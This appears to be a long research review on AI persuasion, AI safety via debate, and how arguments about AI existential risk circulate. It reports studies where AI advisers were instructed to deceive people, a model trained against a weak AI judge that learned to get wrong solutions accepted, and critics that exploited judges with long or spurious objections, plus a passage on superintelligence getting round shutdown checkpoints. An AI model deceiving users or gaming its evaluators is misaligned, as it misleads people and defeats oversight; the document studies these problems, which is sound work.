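People in the quiz also showed some sign of learning to resist Claude when it argued for wrong answers. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point of that lead with each question, almost entirely because of questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had held firmly to a right answer that Claude argued against, they went along with Claude less often on later questions. There was no such effect when the persuader was human.

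### An adviser that is always wrong

After most conversations with a chatbot, people aren't told the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer.

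In the third experiment, the adviser was an AI that gave either four right answers in a row or four wrong ones. The last question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the last question, after feedback on each answer | Persuaded on the last question, without feedback |
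|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time talked 48% of people out of an answer they had been confidently right about. The gap between 48% and 38% could be chance, but people showed no sign of having learned to distrust the bad adviser. When the last question was the one people were least sure of, as in the second experiment, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

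Feedback made people much harder to mislead if the adviser had a bad record. It also seems to have made them easier to mislead if the adviser had a good one, since they gave up a correct answer 67% of the time. People also didn't learn from feedback why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the AI had instructions to deceive people, but those who had watched it fail four times thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception.

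People without feedback sometimes noticed that an argument was bad. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But those who had resisted a false answer didn't become more suspicious of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

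This seems to conflict with the quiz, where people did become warier of Claude. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers and told them that their partner's input might not be helpful. Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning but didn't pay for accuracy, so their participants had less reason to keep track of the adviser's mistakes. The quiz result also comes from comparing people's behaviour before and after they happened to resist, rather than from assigning them advisers with different records.

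### Only listeners who already knew

The AI's record can affect how people respond to its next argument. To measure the effect of being right separately, Jones and colleagues combined 677 cases from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with someone and its record couldn't account for the result. The AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong, but nearly all of the difference came from confident listeners.

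According to their model, an AI arguing with someone who is 50% confident succeeds 83% of the time if it is right and 82% if it is wrong, so being persuaded is almost no evidence that the AI is right. With someone who is 90% confident, it succeeds 77% of the time if it is right and 60% if it is wrong. Being persuaded should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by about 1.3, a smaller factor than for the blue stamp on a box.

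This shouldn't reassure listeners much, because confidence helps here only when they are right. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

Talking to the AI helped the confident listeners. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare claim about which answer was correct, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. People apparently needed to hear the AI's reasons to find fault with its false claims.

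Some of the remaining advantage for true answers came from the AI giving up, which it did in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer but in only one of 1,467 where it had to defend a true one. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 and left out some of the hardest answers to defend, the AI never gave up in 702 conversations. This part of the advantage disappears as models get better at following instructions, unless developers train them to refuse, as GPT-5.2 did.

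### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies is explained if people resist falsehoods mainly by checking them against what they already know. Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided and found no advantage for true claims on average. Jones and colleagues found almost none among people who were unsure, and Liu and colleagues found some in a quiz where people already knew most of the answers. In the bat-and-ball experiments, a false argument persuaded nobody, and listeners needed only a little arithmetic to check it.

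An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements. Half the participants also read explanations of why each was true or false, written by the much older model GPT-3. The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones, but they were less persuasive when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. A reader can spot a gap in the logic without outside help but needs it to tell an invented fact from a real one.

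People also need facts to check a claim against. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The conversations took place in the days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman. The AI relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on advice not to jump to conclusions. Belief in the theories fell by about 7 points relative to people who had discussed something unrelated. The researchers found much the same after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. An AI can therefore reduce belief in a conspiracy theory with few facts, but nobody tested how well one could promote the same theories. An AI promoting them could invent facts, so a shortage of real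 ones wouldn't limit it.

### What would settle the question

The conspiracy experiments compared promoting theories with arguing against them, and nearly all of the theories were false. Promotion may have an appeal of its own, because it offers listeners something new and agrees with a suspicion they already partly hold. If so, that appeal could have made up for the weaker case for false theories and hidden an advantage for truth. A better experiment would use true and false theories that people find equally plausible at the start, and have an AI argue for and against each. If promoting the true theories moved people by 20 points and promoting the false ones moved them by 13, listeners would be responding to the truth, even though the existing comparison shows no difference.

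Researchers also need to separate what is true from what the model believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend a position that matches their beliefs, although judges who compared arguments in pairs tended to rate those against the model's beliefs as better. Leading models answer most quiz questions correctly, so what looks like an advantage for true claims may only be an advantage for claims the model believes. If so, the model would argue more persuasively for the false answer when it is mistaken. Testing this requires questions that the model gets wrong.

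Some evidence suggests that belief isn't the whole explanation. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, human advisers arguing for the right answer succeeded 57% of the time if they had originally got the question wrong themselves and 55% of the time if they had got it right.

The advantage of arguing for true claims may shrink as persuaders improve. In that experiment, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio from being convinced was therefore about 2 for a human persuader and only about 1.2 for GPT-5. The smaller advantage for GPT-5 could be due to chance, and finding out whether there is a trend would take a larger experiment, repeated with successive models.

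Almost all of these listeners had to judge the AI's claims from memory. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which tools for verifying a chatbot's information made people more sceptical. Scepticism alone wouldn't give true claims an advantage, because people might reject more claims of both kinds. The tools would have to make false claims less persuasive without doing the same to true ones. They would also have to work against paltering, in which someone misleads people using only true claims.

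## Whether truth wins when both sides argue

In most experiments on AI persuasion, nobody argues against the persuader. Defenders of open argument since Mill have expected an opponent to supply what the first speaker left out. Economists have worked out when opponents have a reason to do this, and AI researchers have tried to use it to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

### Two informed rivals and a credulous buyer

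Unraveling depends on listeners assuming the worst when a speaker stays silent, and the listeners in Jin's experiment weren't suspicious enough. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined whether competition between speakers could make up for this.

Suppose the product with five quality levels has a completely credulous buyer, who pays 3 unless somebody proves a different quality. A rival firm also knows the quality, can prove it, and wants the buyer to pay as little as possible. The seller will prove a quality of 4 or 5, and the rival will prove a quality of 1 or 2. If the quality is 3, neither gains by proving it. The buyer therefore always pays the correct price without suspecting anyone.

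This works because whenever the buyer is wrong, one of the firms gains by correcting the mistake and has the proof. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs less scepticism and background knowledge, and may need none. But competition isn't always enough. A credulous buyer can still overpay if the rival doesn't know the quality or if both firms profit from the same mistake.

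An opponent can also help the naive listener at the diamond auction, who was 96% confident in the empty box B after hearing the eight signs in its favour. If A's arguer then lists the other twelve signs, the listener's confidence in B falls to 16%, the same as if they had seen the full list. But if each arguer has time for only eight signs, the speeches cancel out and the listener ends at 50%, no longer misled but no better able to find the diamond than before the speeches.

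### Adding a defence lawyer

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies senders who choose what to investigate and must publish the results. Each sender can add to the information the others reveal but can't remove any of it, so the senders stop only when none of them would gain from revealing more.

In the earlier example, the prosecutor gets 60 of 100 defendants convicted although only 30 are guilty, because half of those 60 are guilty, which just meets the judge's 50% threshold. If a defence lawyer could commission tests too, a test that conclusively identified one of the guilty would leave 29 guilty people among the other 59, or 49%, and the judge would acquit all 59. The prosecutor could reply with a test that cleared one innocent person, which would return the share to 50% and get the remaining 58 convicted. One side or the other can always gain from a further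 test until the judge knows the truth about everyone. The judge then gets all 100 verdicts right, compared with 70 when only the prosecutor investigates.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative overall. But they note that competing senders may settle on revealing different facts instead of more facts, which can leave the listener worse off. Wu and Ye (2021), whose paper is also called *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders in a laboratory and found that the two revealed more in total.

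These tests cost nothing, but real evidence is often expensive to prepare. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) considers senders who each may or may not have evidence, like the managers in Dye's model. Adding a second sender doesn't change what the first one discloses if disclosure is free, but each discloses less if it is costly. A sender who stays silent to save money leaves the listener with too low an opinion of that sender's evidence. But the sender expects the other side's evidence to move the listener closer to the truth on average, and so has less reason to pay to disclose. This happens even if the two senders want opposite things, and the listener is sometimes better off with one sender than with two opposed ones.

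A penalty for hiding evidence has the reverse effect. Each sender discloses more when there is a second sender, because a sender who hides bad evidence expects the other side to undo some of the benefit. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Their model suggests that adversarial procedures work better with a duty to disclose.

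### Questions with more than two sides

Yudkowsky writes in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that most courts assume every case has exactly two sides and that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. He thinks two clever arguers at the diamond auction would be almost as good as one curious inquirer. They may even be better if evidence takes work to find. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), who showed that in that case hiring two opposed advocates is more effective than hiring one neutral investigator.

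Yudkowsky warns that many questions have more than two sides. Suppose the auction has a third box, C, whose owner hasn't hired anyone. The arguers for A and B will each point out faults in the other's box, but neither will mention a blue stamp on C, because it would hurt both their cases. Similarly, two makers of gas furnaces may expose every weakness in each other's products without telling the customer that a heat pump might cost less. A listener who has heard a fierce dispute may feel sure of having heard all the relevant evidence, even though the speakers argued over only two of the possible answers.

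### AI debate

Training AI systems on people's ratings fails when the answers are too difficult for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue with each other instead. Each system answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win.

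The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* presents as support its finding that models argue best for what they believe. But that finding concerns how hard it is to lie, and the claim also requires that an opponent can refute the lie.

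A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because it follows only the disputed parts. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

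Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains questions that a computer can answer quickly. NP contains questions where it can quickly check a solution that someone else supplies, as with a completed sudoku. A judge listening to one advocate can handle questions in NP. With two debaters, the judge can handle questions of the form

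∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that for question q, Alice can make some statement x that the judge H will accept no matter what reply y Bob makes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

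Real debaters and the people who judge them make mistakes. The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to a simple program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, so the experiment tested filtering but not lying.

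### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob wins only if he knows which half contains the mistake. If he can't tell, Alice may win with a false total. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the problem as a major obstacle to designing debates that provably reach the truth. Barnes and Christiano encountered it in 2020 when they had people debate physics questions.

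Suppose Alice supports a false claim with a hundred-step argument. One step is wrong, but not even she knows which. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false, but every step looks 99% likely to be right. If he has to choose one to attack, he will almost certainly pick a sound one, which Alice can defend. The judge can't rule against Alice just because Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, since Bob could say the same about a long argument that was correct.

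*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

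Bob can think each step of the hundred-step argument is 99% likely to be right and still doubt the conclusion, because if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't point to a step that Bob has clearly misjudged.

To ensure that Alice wins when she is right, the method also needs to assume stability, which means that small changes in the estimates for the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. The hundred-step argument isn't stable. If each step were 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion would be 90% likely, but both debaters may be unable to tell 99% from 99.9%. Alice could therefore lose with an argument that had no mistakes. When stability does hold, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

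Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest estimator can beat an incorrect argument even without stability. This makes sense for training an AI system, where rejecting a correct answer is mostly a waste. It is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to act on a warning, because they may be harmed if they reject a correct one.

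### Debates before human judges

Many tests of debate have used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In early experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) held longer debates between people, who could quote from the story. They compared these with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

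In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges make more mistakes when a consultant, who argues without an opponent, is more capable, because they agree with the consultant more often. This contrast is some of the best evidence that judges benefit from hearing an opponent.

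Debate probably helps partly because the story is hidden from the judges. It helps less when judges can read the text, which suggests that the debaters were partly just finding the right passage. More recent experiments use questions without a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

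| Experiment | Judges' accuracy before and after a debate | Judges' accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy did the most harm to people who started with mainstream views. When the consultant disagreed with them, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

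The judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved by 16 points, but they started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. A debate that only made them abandon their first answers and guess would have produced about half of that gain. The debate and consultancy groups also finished only nine points apart, which could be due to chance in groups of fewer than 100 people. Rahman and colleagues provide firmer evidence that debate beats consultancy.

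Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from a debate. When they kept only the answers from judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, though this left just over a quarter of the answers. When they combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another made no difference.

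### Debates before AI judges

Developers would like to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive, but results with AI judges are much less consistent. In Carro's experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. When a judge is already right 85% of the time, hearing a stronger model argue for the wrong answer puts many more right answers at risk than there are wrong ones to correct.

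Sometimes the persuasive side beats the correct one. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), each side spoke once before a judge, which was one of five freely available models, and a persuasive style could make the judge reject a factual answer for a false one. Carro and colleagues saw something similar when a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The researchers had instructed some copies to start with false beliefs, so the copies that kept wrong answers may just have been following their instructions. When the panel contained different models, the pattern reversed, and those in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

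Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to explain why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with letting the proposer argue alone. Neither copy had to argue against its own assessment, so the lone proposer is a fairer comparison than a consultant assigned an answer to defend. The table shows the change in a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

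| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which one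 matters more. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The judges who benefited had something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. People listening to an argument about politics or ancient history seldom have anything so decisive, and it isn't known whether a critic would help them as much.

### Training debaters to win

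These experiments tested models that hadn't been trained to persuade the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that such training can make models better at finding flaws and also better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Researchers trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In another version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic made little difference to peak accuracy, but without it the accuracy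 didn't last, which matters in fields where developers have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that training for debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but they admit that it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They describe a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

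So an opponent doesn't remove the danger of selecting arguments for persuasiveness, because both sides are still trying to persuade the judge. An opponent helps only if exposing a real flaw is an easier way to win than inventing one. Letting the solver reply to the critic may make it harder to win with an invented flaw. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver began to exploit it sooner, but allowing replies offset this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, perhaps because their critics hadn't learned to exploit the judge and so left less for the solver to correct.

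### Unequal opponents

In most of these debates, copies of the same model argued both sides, so neither side had a better advocate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the right side wins 70% of debates between equally skilled debaters. A listener should then multiply the odds on the winner's claim by 2.3. If one debater is skilled enough to triple its odds of winning, the right side will win 88% of the time when it has the better debater and 44% when it has the worse one.

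If chance decides which side gets the better debater, the right side still wins 66% of the time, and trusting the winner is almost as good a policy as before. But if the wrong side always has the better debater, a listener who trusts the winner will be wrong more often than right. The reliability of trusting the winner therefore depends mostly on whether the better debaters tend to be on one side. A listener who knows which debater is better can give less weight to a win by the stronger one and more to a win by the weaker.

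This makes people poor opponents for an AI persuader, since even champion debaters could match one only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A listener could impose similar limits, or ask a second copy of the AI to argue the other side. The two copies are equally skilled, but they have learned the same things and may share false beliefs. If a claim depends on a fact that neither copy knows, both may be unable to correct it even with an incentive to win, like the rival firm that doesn't know the quality of the seller's product.

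## Which arguments about AI risk circulate, and who answers them

Researchers running a debate experiment make sure that each side has a debater, but in public debates people volunteer, and most of the volunteers may be on one side. Several writers think this has happened in the dispute over existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They could be right about which arguments reach listeners whether the risk is large or negligible.

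### Who stays to hear more

The economist Philip Trammell described how a group can come to believe that nearly everyone who understands its case agrees with it. People hear an argument for some unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety is the best use of charitable money. Those who find it weak lose interest and leave. The others stay, raise objections and hear more arguments in reply, and the process repeats. How strong an argument seems to someone depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance, so the people who stay longest tend to be those who overestimated the arguments.

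Suppose 1,000 people hear a case with five steps, and 30% of those who hear each step reject it and leave.

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave | People who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 240 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 168 |

The 168 people who remain accept all five steps. They make up 70% of the 240 who heard the whole case, so a survey of people who know the arguments would find solid support. But if all 1,000 had stayed to the end and reacted to each step independently, only 17% would have accepted all five.

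The believers also seem to have a good answer to every sceptic. Whichever step a sceptic rejected, 70% of the people who considered that step accepted it. Suppose the third step is false and the others are true. The 147 people who left at the third step were right, but 343 others accepted it. The other 685 sceptics left because of mistaken objections. A believer who goes through the objections one at a time can truthfully say that most informed people reject each of them.

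The table would look the same if all five steps were true but each convinced only 70% of listeners. A sound case might be more convincing, and if each step convinced 80% of listeners, 328 people would remain instead of 168. But the believers could notice the difference only by counting the people who left. Among those who heard the last step, agreement would rise only from 70% to 80%.

A bad first step can even reduce criticism of the later ones. If 90% of people leave at the first step and 30% at each of the others, the last four steps lose only 76 people in total, compared with 532 in the table, which leaves far fewer people with a reason to criticise those steps. One reader of Trammell's argument compared this to email scams with absurd stories, which put off suspicious people before the scammer has spent any time on them. A movement can benefit in the same way without anyone in it intending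 to.

This assumes that people who leave don't come back and don't publish their reasons. The pattern wouldn't hold if some critics who doubt the second step still worked through the other three and wrote down what they thought was wrong with each, but that is a lot of work to do on a claim they already think is false.

### One community and its scattered critics

Nuño Sempere (2023), a forecaster, drew on Trammell's argument to explain his unease about very high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent much time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. He still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, but objected to people who put it at 80%.

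Sempere had heard some of the people most worried about AI risk say that each newcomer has their own reason for rejecting the theory, and that they can win newcomers over by discussing that reason with them. They took this as a sign that their case was strong. Sempere thought it would happen even if the case were weak, because each newcomer argues alone against replies that a whole community has prepared, and nobody collects the objections and weighs them all against the whole case.

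Other members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time defending Christianity than arguing against it, so an apologist can sincerely feel that opponents keep repeating objections that already have good answers. One forecaster recalled needing some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, and then to see why they don't work. Another pointed out that defenders of evolution once had a similar advantage over creationists and were right. The feeling of winning every argument is therefore weak evidence that a side is right, and also weak evidence that it is wrong.

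The forecasters also saw why asking sceptics for their reasons may not help. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it absurd usually moves on to something else. If pressed, they will probably give a poor argument, and the AI risk community will have a good reply. They might have had a much better argument after working on it for years.

Sempere expected his own essay to suffer from this. He had spent a few days on it, and the community he was criticising could easily spend weeks on a rebuttal. He also worried that he had made himself unable to learn from anyone's arguments, which is the usual drawback of epistemic learned helplessness. He thought he could still change his mind by watching whose predictions about AI came true, by trying the latest models himself, or by deferring to people he had other reasons to trust.

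### The missing door-to-door atheist

The blogger titotal, who is sceptical about AI risk, attributes the imbalance to a "motivation gap", meaning that one side has more reason than the other to put effort into arguing. In titotal's example, a man called Dave has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite, well-prepared preachers knock on his door. Dave wants to be fair, so he waits for atheists to call too, but none come. He looks for them online and finds a forum full of crude jokes, with a few real arguments among them. When he takes those arguments to the preachers, they have an answer to each, so Dave concludes that God probably exists.

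The preachers came because they believe God will punish unbelievers forever, which makes saving them worth any number of afternoons spent knocking on doors. An atheist has no comparable reason to go out, and usually cares more about some other cause. So Dave would have had the same experience whether or not God exists.

Competition between speakers doesn't protect the listener here, because someone who thinks AI risk is negligible usually gains nothing by proving it, unlike the rival firm in Milgrom and Roberts's model. In 2024 titotal estimated that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff, and could find almost no organisation devoted to making the opposing case.

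Critics who do write a long attack tend to have some other motive, such as anger, political rivalry, dislike of particular people or the fun of mocking them, so their criticism is often hostile or careless. A reader who compares it with the calm, thorough work on the other side will think the sceptics have a weak case, even if the sceptics are right. One commenter on titotal's essay doubted that motives matter this much, because the people who do careful work on either side care about the truth and wouldn't write hit pieces if their funding disappeared. Another replied that such people still won't work on a question unless they think it is worth years of their time.

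The climate change debate shows that the less worried side can be better funded. On the simplest version of titotal's theory, people who doubted global warming would have ignored it. But climate policy threatens fossil fuel companies' profits and carbon taxes raise bills, so the companies had a reason to fund doubt and political parties had a reason to spread it. They closed the gap in motivation between the two sides, even though the doubters were wrong. In the dispute over chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the more motivated side was right.

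A listener therefore can't tell from a motivation gap which side is correct. titotal suggests imagining how strong the neglected side's case would be if it had as many full-time advocates, and admits that this is hard. It is also easy to abuse, since a flat-Earther could say that the best arguments for a flat Earth are missing because nobody pays for them. The imagined case should count only when there is reason to think that more work would produce good arguments, such as when capable people keep rejecting a case without explaining why.

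### How much a lopsided effort matters

In the comments on Sempere's essay, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that this kind of selection has only a minor effect. The commenter said that people have been giving reasons not to worry about AI for decades, but agreed that most of this was shallower work, the kind that goes into an editorial or an argument at the office. The commenter thought that after so long, people must have found most of the important considerations on both sides, and that readers can examine the arguments for themselves.

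This reply depends on how much work the neglected side has already done. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side has 20 good arguments to find, and that one person has a 10% chance of finding each of them in a year of work. One year of work then yields about two arguments, ten years yield about 13, and a hundred years yield practically all 20. If the worried side has put in a hundred years and the other side ten, the count is 20 to 13, and a reader gets a fair idea of both cases. If the worried side has put in ten years and the other side one, the count is 13 to 2, even though the ratio of work is the same. People doing shallow work may also keep finding the same two arguments, however many of them there are.

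The MIRI commenter also denied that money explains the imbalance. MIRI began by trying to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and its founder became worried only later. According to the commenter, its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving when it became too gloomy. Machine learning researchers far outnumber the people who worry about extinction, and have professional reasons to say that their work is safe. True claims attract advocates too, so we would also expect many arguments for AI risk if those arguments were good.

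The history is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MIRI took up its views for money. But it doesn't address Trammell's model, in which everyone is sincere and nobody is paid. Machine learning researchers may have a motive to dismiss the risk, but the easiest way to do that is to ignore it. The commenter similarly argued that academics have a strong incentive to avoid the subject because papers on it are hard to publish in leading journals.

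### Whether the gap has closed

Sempere wrote in early 2023, when few people outside the field had given AI risk much thought. Critics have since had far more attention, which at first produced more dismissals than careful rebuttals. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial called talk of AI doomsday fearmongering that distracts from real harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public hears about risk, objects that the journal had no expertise behind it comparable to that of the scientists it was dismissing. The article takes no side on AI, but criticizes *Nature* for sounding certain without having done the work to justify it.

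Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the same imbalance in academic writing. Criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk was common in newspapers, interviews and blogs, but they found hardly any scholarly papers that developed that criticism rigorously. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments with numbered premises and tested each one.

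The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues split this into four supposed effects, one of which is that politicians focus on future AI at the expense of present problems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. They thought the evidence was mostly against the argument. California's governor, for example, had signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

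The second argument is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so reducing those failings would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues answered that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios.

The third is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before AI could destroy it, and could stop at any of them, for example by refusing to build a dangerous system or by switching it off. They replied that a superintelligent system could get round the later checkpoints, and that the early ones require people to recognise the danger and cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause, but no leading AI company joined it.

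Swoboda and colleagues concluded that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to set the risk aside. But the first two are about where to direct attention and money, and someone could accept both and still think extinction likely. Only the checkpoints argument is about whether the danger is real, and the reply to it relies on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning. A sceptic who doubts that anyone will build such a system soon would want to argue about that instead.

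Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors who reconstructed the sceptics' arguments, works at the Future of Life Institute. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and the paper invites critics to improve on its versions of their arguments. But Mill's warning about hearing a case only from those who refute it applies here, because the sceptics had left so little careful work that somebody else had to write their case.

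A more direct answer came after Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complained that critics had no standard argument to respond to until the book appeared. A case spread across thousands of conversations is hard to refute, because the version a critic answers may not be the one its defenders meant.

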